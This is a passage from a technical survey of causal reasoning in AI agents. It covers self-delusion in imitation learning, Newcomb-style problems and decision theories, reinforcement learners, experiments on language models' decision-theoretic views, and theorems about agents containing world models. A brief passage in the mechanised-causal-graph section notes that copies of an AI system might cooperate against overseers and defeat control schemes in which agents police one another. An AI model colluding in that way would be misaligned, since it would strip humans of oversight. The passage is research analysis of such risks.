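- When it is time to act, the model predicts the expert's action, draws its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for having given that action a low probability. This is the *counterfactual* signal, because nobody carries out the expert's action.

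Suppose the model must choose a box twice before either is opened. In the expert's records, the second choice always matches the first, so a model trained on them would repeat its first guess with complete confidence. Under the new method, the model is equally likely to choose either box first, and when it has chosen box 1, the expert recommends box 2 half of the time. The model learns that its first choice is not evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues prove that if the model is flexible enough, ordinary prediction on data of this kind converges to the interventional probabilities.

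The method's main drawback is that the expert must be present throughout. With recordings alone, it fails as soon as the model does something the recorded expert did not, because nobody knows what the expert would have done next. Switching to another recording that begins with the model's action doesn't help, because the prize may have been elsewhere in that episode. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings as an open problem and suggested that it would require assumptions about the hidden facts.

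Douglas and colleagues show that the expert is no longer needed once the demonstrations are recorded, provided that the model can then practise on the real task. In their Padlock game, a player must set 15 switches to match a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The first ten settings are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The experts in the training data know the whole code and never need more than 15 moves. A model can learn the first ten settings from them but can only guess the rest. Because the experts' flips were always right, it predicts that its own guesses will open the lock.

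The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures delusion by comparing the model's probability that the lock has opened with the true probability. It is zero when they match. After training on the experts' games, a small transformer scored 1.386 (ln 4), the score of a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four. The researchers then had the model play, labelled its games by whether the lock really opened, and trained it further on them.

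| | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on experts' games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Then trained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

Practice removed most of the model's false confidence but hardly improved its play. The experts' games were still useful, because the model learned almost nothing about the ten fixed settings from random play (last row).

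Practice works because the model chooses without seeing the hidden part of the code, so its actions are independent of that part. P(opens | a) in the new data therefore equals P(opens | do(a)). The code must be randomized again for each practice game, and the results must come from the lock. Training a model on its own output without such feedback would only confirm its errors. Ortega and colleagues make this point about language models that learn from web pages written by language models.

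Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which the hidden fact is who will make the later moves. A player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a first heart wins half of the time whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, so a model conditioned on winning starts with one a third of the time. The model is too cautious, because after a diamond it would always lay two more and win.

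If the model trains repeatedly on its own winning games, its probability of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that this process leads to an optimal policy, provided that the original policy has some chance of taking each action. But it can be slow. With Russo's two arms, the model would need about 230 rounds to choose the better arm 99% of the time.

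In an experiment with noughts and crosses, two rounds of such training raised a victory-conditioned model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83 when the model moved first. Its measured incoherence did not fall steadily, which is consistent with the theory because the theory guarantees coherence only in the limit.

### Evidence from language-model agents

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on the results of its own actions, so it should reduce self-delusion. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this, though they test only for symptoms of the error.

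Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models written histories of a ten-armed bandit in which one action appeared repeatedly. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to choose the most frequent action regardless of its reward, much like the deluded bandit player. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained at most ten repetitions, but the share stayed high with many repetitions. Without this training, the 27-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent action only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best action it had tried and left others unexplored.

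*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested a longer task, in which a model received a word each turn, looked up its number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier turns. They scored only whether the latest addition was right, so an inherited wrong total didn't count against the model. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, and larger models had the same weakness. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text treats the errors as evidence of a careless writer and continues as that writer would.

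Qwen3 models that reason before answering, trained with reinforcement learning, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites this result and adds that the difficulty of each step matters. Qwen3 models could keep a counter that went up by one each turn, although they had failed to keep the running total.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the reasoning models' success. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may be less influenced by the past because the record omits their earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their previous answers, and deleting old turns also helped models that do not reason first. This suggests the reasoning models may partly avoid the error by ignoring their past actions. That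 works for the running total, where only the last few turns matter, but an agent playing a bandit must remember which arm it chose to learn from the payout.

The problem also seems to occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read failed attempts by language-model agents on three benchmarks and judged that the agents' earlier mistakes had led to similar failures in about 20% of cases on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective.

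A model can treat its own words as interventions only if it can tell them from words written by others. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models can do this to some extent. The *entropy* of a model's next-word predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, was three to four times lower when the model was continuing its own text than when it was continuing text from elsewhere. A base model, trained only to predict text, barely distinguished its chat version's answers from those of other models. In OLMo 3, the difference appeared after training on example conversations, at first only in the assistant's part of the dialogue, and reinforcement learning increased it.

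A model must recognise its own text to avoid self-delusion, but recognising it is not enough. We would also expect a deluded model to have low entropy after its own words, because making a guess makes it surer of that guess. To test for self-delusion, one could hide a fact from a model, have it guess, and check whether guessing changed the probability it gives to that fact.

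## Newcomb's problem for AI agents whose choices can be predicted

In the prize-or-frog problem, the model's choice was unrelated to where the prize was, so it was a mistake to treat the choice as evidence. But an agent's choice can be evidence about a hidden fact if someone predicted the choice and acted on the prediction. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing.

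Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. Evidential decision theory then gives

- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − p) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

With p = 0.99 these are $990,000 and $11,000. They are equal at p = 0.5005, so the evidential theorist will one-box even if the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. Causal decision theory uses a single probability q that the opaque box is full, because the choice cannot change what is in it:

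- one-boxing: q × 1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every q, and the predictor's accuracy makes no difference.

### An environment that contains the agent

Savage's formula can give either answer, depending on the choice of states. If the states are "full" and "empty", and each has the same probability whichever act the agent chooses, the agent should two-box. If the states are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", with probabilities p and 1 − p, it should one-box. The act is evidence about the first pair of states but does not influence them, while it influences the second pair but is not evidence about them. Savage's axioms do not determine which pair to use.

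Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that AI researchers usually assume the environment has no information about the agent except what it gets from the agent's actions. This is accurate for a chess program, but not for a program whose source code others can read. Something hidden from the agent may then influence both its action and what happens next. The predictor doesn't have to be very accurate for Newcomb's problem to arise if the stakes are high, and Everitt and colleagues give everyday examples, such as employers predicting whether their employees are trustworthy.

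### Three ways to value a sequence of actions

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Let h be the history of actions and observations so far, a the next action, e the observation that follows it, and u(e) the utility of that observation. The agent follows a policy π until a fixed final step. Its value can be calculated in three ways:

V_next(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a) [u(e) + V_next(h, a, e)]

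V_policy(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, a, π) [u(e) + V_policy(h, a, e)]

V_causal(h, a) = Σₑ P(e | h, do(a)) [u(e) + V_causal(h, a, e)]

The last term in each line is the value of continuing with π after e. The first formula takes only the next action as evidence about the hidden state s, so the agent's belief is P(s | h, a). The second also takes the agent's planned later actions as evidence, giving P(s | h, a, π), and the third takes neither, giving P(s | h). All three count past actions as evidence, which is safe only if the agent's model correctly describes how the hidden state influences the agent's actions.

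The three disagree in a problem that resembles the smoking gene. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes them fond of cats, and falling ill from it lowers an agent's payoff by 10. An agent can see a doctor who removes any infection, which lowers the payoff by 4. Among agents who skip the doctor, all the healthy ones and 20% of the infected meet a kitten. The other 80% of the infected fall ill immediately. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the payoff and has no effect on health. Of the agents who meet the kitten, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet it.

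Consider an agent that skips the doctor and values only its next action as evidence. If it meets the kitten and doesn't pet it, its probability of infection is 1/21, so not petting is worth −10/21, or about −0.48. Petting would be worth −3.44, so it would not pet. But it has a 0.4 chance of falling ill before any kitten appears, and skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.48) = −4.29

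which is worse than the doctor's −4. For the causal agent, meeting the kitten lowers the probability of infection to 1/6, and petting doesn't change it. Petting is then worth −0.67 and not petting −1.67. An agent that conditions on its whole policy already counts its plan not to pet as a sign of health.

| | Value of skipping the doctor | Sees the doctor? | Would pet a kitten? |
|---|---|---|---|
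| Next action as evidence | −4.29 | yes | no |
| Whole policy as evidence | −3.55 | no | no |
| Causal | −4.40 | yes | yes |

Since planning not to pet doesn't cure anyone, agents who skip the doctor and don't pet will average −5. The policy-evidential agent is worse off than the other two.

However, the −3.55 depends on an odd feature of the model. Agents who fall ill immediately never meet a kitten, but the model still gives them a meaningless second action, and half of them count as having followed the plan "don't pet". If all of them counted, the value would be −5.12 and this agent would see the doctor too. If we instead classify agents by what they would have done had they met a kitten, those who would not have petted it have a 0.2 probability of infection. Skipping the doctor is then worth −2, so the agent again skips the doctor. "Conditioning on a policy" is therefore ambiguous unless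 the policy is a variable in the model.

Newcomb's problem also changes when there is more than one step. Suppose the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once it has looked, its choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so even an evidential agent will take both boxes. Suppose also that the predictor is 99% accurate and the box is equally likely to be full or empty. An agent that uses its next action as evidence then values looking at $501,000 and not looking at $990,000, so it would pay up to $489,000 to avoid looking, even though the information is free.

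Before the prediction, the causal agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. It signs because the contract will cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, and it ends up with $700,000. An evidential agent refuses the contract and expects $990,000. Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is satisfactory, since causal agents do badly in the Newcomb problems and evidential agents with the parasite.

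Everitt and colleagues also show how much the causal calculation depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Any model can be rewritten with a single hidden state, treating what was hidden as chance, and the probability of each action and observation given the history stays the same. Both kinds of evidential agent choose as before, but the causal agent now chooses like the evidential agent that uses its next action as evidence. They regard the general question of what belongs in the hidden state as open.

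### Intervening on the action or on the rule behind it

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the policy a variable. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which sets its probabilities given its other parents. The mechanism of an action is the agent's decision rule. For Newcomb's problem the important arrows are

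- decision rule → action → payoff
- decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

An evidential theorist conditions on the action, which is evidence about the agent's decision rule and so about the prediction. A causal theorist intervenes on the action, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the action. The action is then no longer evidence about the prediction, so two-boxing is better. Intervening on the rule instead changes both the action and the prediction, so one-boxing is better.

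Everitt and colleagues had proved that intervening on a whole policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. This does not contradict the work of MacDermott and colleagues, because their intervention changes what the predictor examines, while the one in the earlier proof only sets the actions one by one.

Transparent Newcomb separates the theories further. In this problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent that conditions on what it sees will always take both boxes, and with a 99% accurate predictor it will average $11,000. An agent that takes only the second box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, will average $990,010. To get this result, the agent has to choose its rule without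 conditioning on its present observation, which MacDermott and colleagues call being *updateless*.

In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting is better for each whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If the agent evaluates its options by intervening on one copy's rule, the other copy stays the same, so the agent should defect. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory*, the agent instead considers changing what the program computes wherever it runs, so it should cooperate.

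| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on the action (evidential) | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Intervene on the action (causal) | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Condition on the rule | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Intervene on the rule | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Intervene on the shared program (functional) | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

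These calculations require different data. An experimenter can learn the effects of an action by assigning actions at random, provided the predictor cannot foresee the assignment. An experimenter can learn the effects of a rule by assigning rules at random and letting the predictor respond to them. Conditioning requires only observations of similar agents. For functional decision theory, MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover what would happen if its program computed something else.

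Intervening on the rule seems most useful for someone designing an AI system. The designer chooses the software before anyone predicts what it will do, so the choice can influence the predictions. Even causal decision theory then recommends building a one-boxer, for the same reason that the causal agent signs the contract. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is mainly about what an agent should do once the prediction has been made.

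MacDermott and colleagues note that several proposals for controlling AI rely on agents policing one another, in the hope that none will find it worthwhile to cooperate against the overseers. Copies of a system might cooperate anyway if they reason as described in the first or last row of the table.

### What reinforcement learners do

Few designers specify a decision theory. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) study which policies an ordinary reinforcement learner can settle on when the environment reacts to its policy. In their example, a self-driving car decides at random each morning whether to drive carefully or aggressively, and other drivers don't know which it chose. Careful driving may well get better results in this experiment. But if every car of that type always drives carefully, other drivers will learn this and cut in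 front of it, an effect of the policy that randomising the actions did not reveal.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller payoffs. If the agent one-boxes with probability q, the opaque box contains 10 with probability q and is otherwise empty, and two-boxing adds 5. The expected rewards are

- one-boxing: 10q
- two-boxing: 10q + 5
- the policy as a whole: q × 10q + (1 − q)(10q + 5) = 5 + 5q

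The best policy is to always one-box, which earns 10. But a learner that estimates the value of each action will not keep to it. When it one-boxes nearly all the time, its occasional experiments with two-boxing earn 15 instead of 10, so it two-boxes more often. The box is then full less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner converges, it converges to always two-boxing, which earns 5.

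Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose the learner eventually takes only the actions it values most, and its estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on. It can then settle only on a policy that is ratifiable in roughly Jeffrey's sense, meaning that no action would do better while the policy stays the same. Standard algorithms such as Q-learning meet the accuracy condition if they keep exploring and adjust their learning rates suitably. A learner that stops exploring might keep one-boxing, because it may never discover that two-boxing pays more.

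Some learning algorithms never settle on a policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death goes to the city where he expects to find the agent, and the agent must choose between Damascus and Aleppo. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability ½. An algorithm that takes the action with the highest estimated value, except for rare experiments, cannot do this, so its highest-valued action keeps changing. Algorithms that choose more randomly when two actions have similar estimated values can settle on mixed policies in many problems, but Bell and colleagues construct a problem in which they also fail to settle.

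The contents of the box depend on the learner's policy. Once the policy is fixed, the action drawn from it gives no further information about the contents, so P(reward | action) and P(reward | do(action)) are equal. The two-boxing learner estimates both correctly and does not confuse observing with doing. It does badly because these probabilities change when its policy does, and it has no estimate of that effect.

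If the predictor instead forecasts each action with fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably, the average reward is higher after one-boxing than after two-boxing. Bell and colleagues point out that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the same algorithm will learn to one-box. Whether a reinforcement learner acts as causal or evidential decision theory recommends therefore depends partly on whether the predictor can predict its exploratory actions.

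One solution is to estimate the value of whole policies. Bell and colleagues cite work in which learners that do this converge to the best policy among those they consider, but it is unclear how practical this is for large systems. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) follows up on their result with an agent for bandits and simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent plans to maximize the lowest expected reward consistent with its uncertain beliefs.

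An agent's behaviour can also depend on the source of its reward. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score given by an overseer, based on the expected utility of the agent's action. The overseer needs a decision theory to calculate that expected utility, and in some situations the overseer's theory, rather than the agent's, describes how the agent behaves.

### What language models say and learn

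Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Newcomb's problem, and the best ones now answer almost all questions about such cases correctly when there is a correct answer. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about predictors and copies, has 407 questions of this kind, such as what a given theory recommends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly in August 2026. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

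That score measures whether a model can apply the theories, not which one it favours. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal test of models from early 2026, in which all of them one-boxed but chose to smoke in the smoking-gene problem. This combination fits functional decision theory better than the simple evidential or causal rule. The post also describes a 2024 study in which more capable models were more likely to one-box.

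Training can shift these views. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an experiment in which Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy received 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1 and the defector gained 2. During training, Kimi attempted each problem 16 times. Each attempt's score was its average result against the other 15, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average.

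Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Each cooperator then averages −0.07 and each defector 1.07, so the training reinforces defection. Defectors score higher in any mixed group, even though attempts earn 1 each when all cooperate and 0 when all defect. As in Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the learner compares actions while the policy behind the other attempts stays fixed.

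After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. It called cooperation with a twin irrational in none of 20 answers before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards. DTBench also has 130 questions about a model's own attitudes. On these, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from the evidential to the causal side, and 2 moved the other way. By comparison, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each favoured functional decision theory in all 100 of its answers.

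This is good evidence that rewarding a model's choices can change the decision theory it endorses in the abstract. It does not show how large the effect is in commercial training, which is unlikely to use exact twins and may encourage defection much less. The experimenters also chose their setup to make the effect easy to observe, and suggest that developers might easily override it by training for the attitudes they want.

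## Theorems on what robust and general agents must have learned

Kimi's training changed its views on decision theory although nobody had programmed a theory into it. Training might also give an agent a causal model that its designers never specified. Several theorems published since 2024 give conditions under which a successful agent must have learned one.

The idea is much older. People often summarise a theorem that Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970 as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. A controller that does the same thing in every state meets this condition without modelling the system.

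### Good decisions in a changed environment

Richens and Everitt describe a decision problem with a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph that includes a decision and a utility. The arrows into the decision come from the variables the agent can observe. Their theorem concerns an observer who knows the list of variables and the utility function and can see the agent's decisions, but does not know the other arrows or the probabilities.

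One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether to give patients a painkiller. Two diseases, A and B, determine how much it helps, but neither can be observed directly. Suppose the benefit of the drug, minus its cost, is as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Has B | Doesn't have B |
|---|---|---|
| Has A | 6 | 3 |
| Doesn't have A | 2 | −2 |

Half the patients have A. A causes B, so 80% of patients with A have B, compared with 20% of the others. The drug's average benefit is 2.1, and the doctor should give it to everyone. These statistics would be the same if B caused A with the same percentages.

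Richens and Everitt model changes to the environment as *local interventions*, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as setting it to a constant or swapping true and false. They also allow mixtures, which apply one intervention with probability q and another otherwise. They leave out interventions like "make B depend on A" because these would create a loop if B causes A, so using them would require already knowing part of the graph.

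An agent satisfies a *regret bound* δ if, after every one of these changes, its expected utility is within δ of the best possible. The theorem has two further conditions:

- The decision affects utility directly, and not by changing other variables that affect utility.
- No single policy is best for every possible distribution of the environment's variables.

Given these conditions, the observer can recover the causal graph over all variables that influence utility, and its probabilities, from the agent's policies alone. The recovery is exact if δ is zero. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ.

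This holds for "almost all" decision problems, which excludes some finely tuned ones. For example, if a variable affects the spread of the payoff but not its average, changing the variable never changes the best decision, so we can't learn anything about the variable from the agent's choices.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these changes and for any utility function over the same variables.

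### Reading the model off the agent's decisions

Good decisions depend on the direction of the arrow. Suppose a treatment has cured B throughout the ward. Half the patients still have A, so the painkiller's average benefit is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0.5, and the doctor should still give it. A doctor who thought B caused A would expect only 20% of patients to have A now, calculate a benefit of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, withhold the drug, and lose 0.5 per patient.

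The proof uses mixtures to turn such decisions into exact probabilities. Suppose that a fraction q of the patients have been cured of B alone and the rest of both diseases, and that the doctor can't tell who is who. The average benefit of the drug is 0.5q − 2(1 − q), which is positive when q is above 0.8. An optimal doctor therefore starts giving the drug at q = 0.8. The observer doesn't know how common A is after B is cured, but can call this probability p and solve

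0.8 × [3p − 2(1 − p)] − 0.2 × 2 = 0

which gives p = 0.5. Repeating this for the other interventions gives the whole model. (Some of them, such as giving everyone a disease, would have to be hypothetical or take place in a simulation.)

| Intervention, with probability q | Alternative | Doctor switches at | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure A | Give everyone A and B | q = 0.83 | B: 0.2 |
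| Give everyone A | Cure A and B | q = 0.27 | B: 0.8 |
| Cure B | Cure A and B | q = 0.80 | A: 0.5 |
| Give everyone B | Cure A and B | q = 0.33 | A: 0.5 |

Changing A changes how common B is, but changing B has no effect on A, so the arrow runs from A to B. With more variables, the proof starts with the direct causes of utility and works backwards, using the probabilities already found to calculate those of variables further upstream.

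If the doctor is allowed a regret of 0.1, the switch in the third row can happen anywhere between q = 0.76 and q = 0.84. The observer's estimate of p could then be anything from 0.48 to 0.53. In the last row, the estimate could be anything from 0.43 to 0.58. With ranges this wide, the observer couldn't detect a very small effect of B on A. Richens and Everitt's method draws an arrow only when the ranges don't overlap, so it can miss weak influences but doesn't add false ones.

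They tested a version of the method on 1,000 randomly generated problems with two hidden variables and a choice between two decisions. The simulated agents chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. Even when the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the method tolerates fairly poor decisions, but not that trained agents acquire causal models, because they calculated the simulated agents' decisions from the true model.

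### How much the theorem demands

Low regret under every mixture of local interventions is a very strong requirement. Suppose the doctor works only in the original ward and in the ward where B has been cured. Giving everyone the drug is the best policy in both, and the doctor can follow it without knowing how the diseases are related. Richens and Everitt expect that agents that can handle a smaller set of changes will still have some causal knowledge. How much they have depends on whether the changes ever call for a different decision.

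How the agent adapts also matters, because the theorem only requires that it end up with a good policy in each changed environment. Richens and Everitt mention that their doctor might find this policy by trial and error, giving the drug to random patients in each new ward and watching the results. Such a doctor could satisfy the regret bound without thinking about A and B. An observer who knew what had been done in each ward could still reconstruct the graph from the doctor's policies, but the doctor would not have needed it. The claim that the agent "must have learned" a causal model is much more convincing for an agent that is told what has changed and has to act well immediately.

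For agents of that kind, the theorem implies that if the training data can't show whether A causes B or B causes A, no learning algorithm can guarantee good decisions after every change, however large the network. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the learning problem. Rewarding an agent for coping with many environments encourages it to learn a causal model, but it can't learn one that its data and assumptions leave undetermined.

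The most serious restriction for planners is that the decision must not work through intermediate variables. The painkiller meets this condition because it relieves pain without affecting either disease. But most plans work by changing the environment, as when the cook breaks an egg into the bowl and affects the other eggs. The condition excludes Markov decision processes in which actions influence later states, the standard setting of reinforcement learning. Richens and Everitt said that the condition mainly simplified the proofs and that they expected the result to hold without it.

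Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove such an extension, which covers cases like a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from agents that respond optimally to each change, and can use any causal knowledge the observer already has. They also give conditions under which a single robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model, which can then be used to calculate the best policies for other agents in the same environment. They apply the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. This makes the theory much more relevant to planners, although optimal responses to every change are even harder to achieve than low regret.

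### Agents that can reach many goals

An agent might instead face many different goals in an environment that never changes. *General agents contain world models* proves that an agent good enough at achieving these goals must have learned a transition model, P(s′ | s, a).

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, with fixed transition probabilities and an agent that fully observes the current state. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "go to the kitchen, then clean it, then return to the charger", or a choice between sequences, such as "repair the machine or alert an engineer". Its *depth* n is the largest number of subgoals in any one sequence. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

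One can then estimate every transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 0.224 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.022 |

So even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned accurate probabilities if it can handle very long goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, which matters for a planner that has to avoid rare disasters. If P is 0.01, the maximum error at depth 101 is 0.014 even for a perfect agent, which is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

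The proof again relies on finding the point at which the agent switches. Suppose that turning a handle opens a door with probability 0.7. The robot can meet its goal by pressing a red button and then turning the handle ten times with at most k successes, or by pressing a blue button and then turning it ten times with more than k successes. The chance of at most six successes is 0.35, and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The observer takes the midpoint, 6.5 out of 10, as the estimate of the probability, which gives 0.65. With a hundred attempts, the estimate would be 0.695.

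*General agents contain world models* also proves that if an agent cares only about the next state, even an optimal policy implies no limits on any individual transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to reach the target state, but not whether the chance is 2% or 90%. An agent with a longer goal may have to compare the chances of success on different routes, which requires knowing the probabilities themselves.

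An experiment tested the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model from behaviour, but not how well it works on agents trained without one.

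Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, as long as their failure rate is below ½. Some limit is necessary because an agent that knows nothing about the door can toss a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons, then do its best, and its failure rate will never be above ½. Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be competent at fewer goals than the original theorem required, and that the extension covers agents that see only part of the state.

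### Transition models, causal graphs and counterfactuals

A transition model contains less information than a causal graph. Suppose each state records whether there is fire and whether there is smoke, and that fire produces smoke within a single time step. Almost any transition probabilities then fit either an arrow from fire to smoke or one from smoke to fire, just as passive observations of the two would. If none of the agent's actions clears the smoke directly, the agent can achieve all its goals as well as possible without knowing which direction is right. The direction starts to matter when someone else clears the smoke.

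*General agents contain world models* concludes that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. The three types of model answer different questions:

| Model | What it predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transition model | The next state after each of the agent's own actions | Will the door open if the robot turns the handle? |
| Interventional model, such as a causal graph with probabilities | The result of setting any variable in the model | What happens to the fire if someone clears the smoke? |
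| Counterfactual model | What would have happened in the same case under another action | The handle failed. Would pushing the door have worked? |

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) makes more realistic assumptions about competence. The earlier theorem about goals assumes a limit on the agent's failure rate for every goal. Nayebi assumes only low *average* regret over a set of either-or goals like the one with the buttons, so the agent may do very badly on a few of them. It may also randomize its choices.

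In the argument, each choice is a bet. If one alternative succeeds with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that picks the worse one with probability w succeeds 0.8 − 0.6w of the time. Its regret, as a share of the best possible success rate, is 0.6w/0.8 = 0.75w, so an agent with a regret of 0.15 picks the worse alternative 20% of the time. An agent with low regret must get most of the clear-cut bets right, and its choices across these bets together reveal the transition probabilities.

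With n attempts per goal and an average regret of r, one version of Nayebi's bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5r

plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.02, this is about 0.047. Longer goals reduce only the part that depends on n. If the average regret stays at 0.02, the bound never falls below 0.03, whereas the bound in the earlier theorem falls to zero as the goals get longer. This is the price of allowing the agent to fail badly at some goals.

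Nayebi then shows that the recovered probabilities approximate P(s′ | s, do(a)), provided that choosing an action counts as intervening on it. Without this condition, the theorem gives only the probabilities of what happens after the agent acts. The causal interpretation comes from the condition, which is the same assumption that Schulte and Poupart defend for agents that learn from their own actions. The result also covers only the agent's actions, so the direction of the arrow between fire and smoke is still unknown.

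An observer can't recover counterfactuals from an agent's behaviour, even if the agent is perfect. Suppose that turning a handle and pushing a door each work half the time, and that a hidden latch resets at random before every attempt. In one building, the latch either lets both methods work or blocks both. In another, it always lets exactly one work. If the handle has just failed, pushing instead would certainly have failed in the first building and worked in the second. But the two buildings have the same transition probabilities, so the same policy is best in both for every goal, and an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour which building it is in. The exception is a world without chance, where the transition model already gives the outcome of every action.

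### Agents that have to work out where they are

In Richens and Everitt's idealised case, the agent is told how its environment has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents must keep in memory when they have to infer this from experience.

Suppose a robot works in two buildings with identical junctions. To reach its goal, it has to turn left in one building and right in the other. If it has the same memory at both junctions, it will choose left with the same probability in both, so it must do badly in at least one building. A robot that does well in both must therefore remember something that distinguishes the two buildings.

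Yamin and colleagues make this precise. Let ε be how far the agent's total value falls short of the best possible, g the cost of a wrong turn, ρ the minimum probability that a near-optimal agent reaches the junction at step t, and γ the discount factor. For each building, define

η = ε / (ργᵗg)

The agent's memories at the two junctions must then differ by at least 1 − η₁ − η₂, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. If the robot always reaches the junction at step 10, γ is 0.99, a wrong turn reduces the reward by 1, and the shortfall is 0.1, the memories must differ by at least 0.78.

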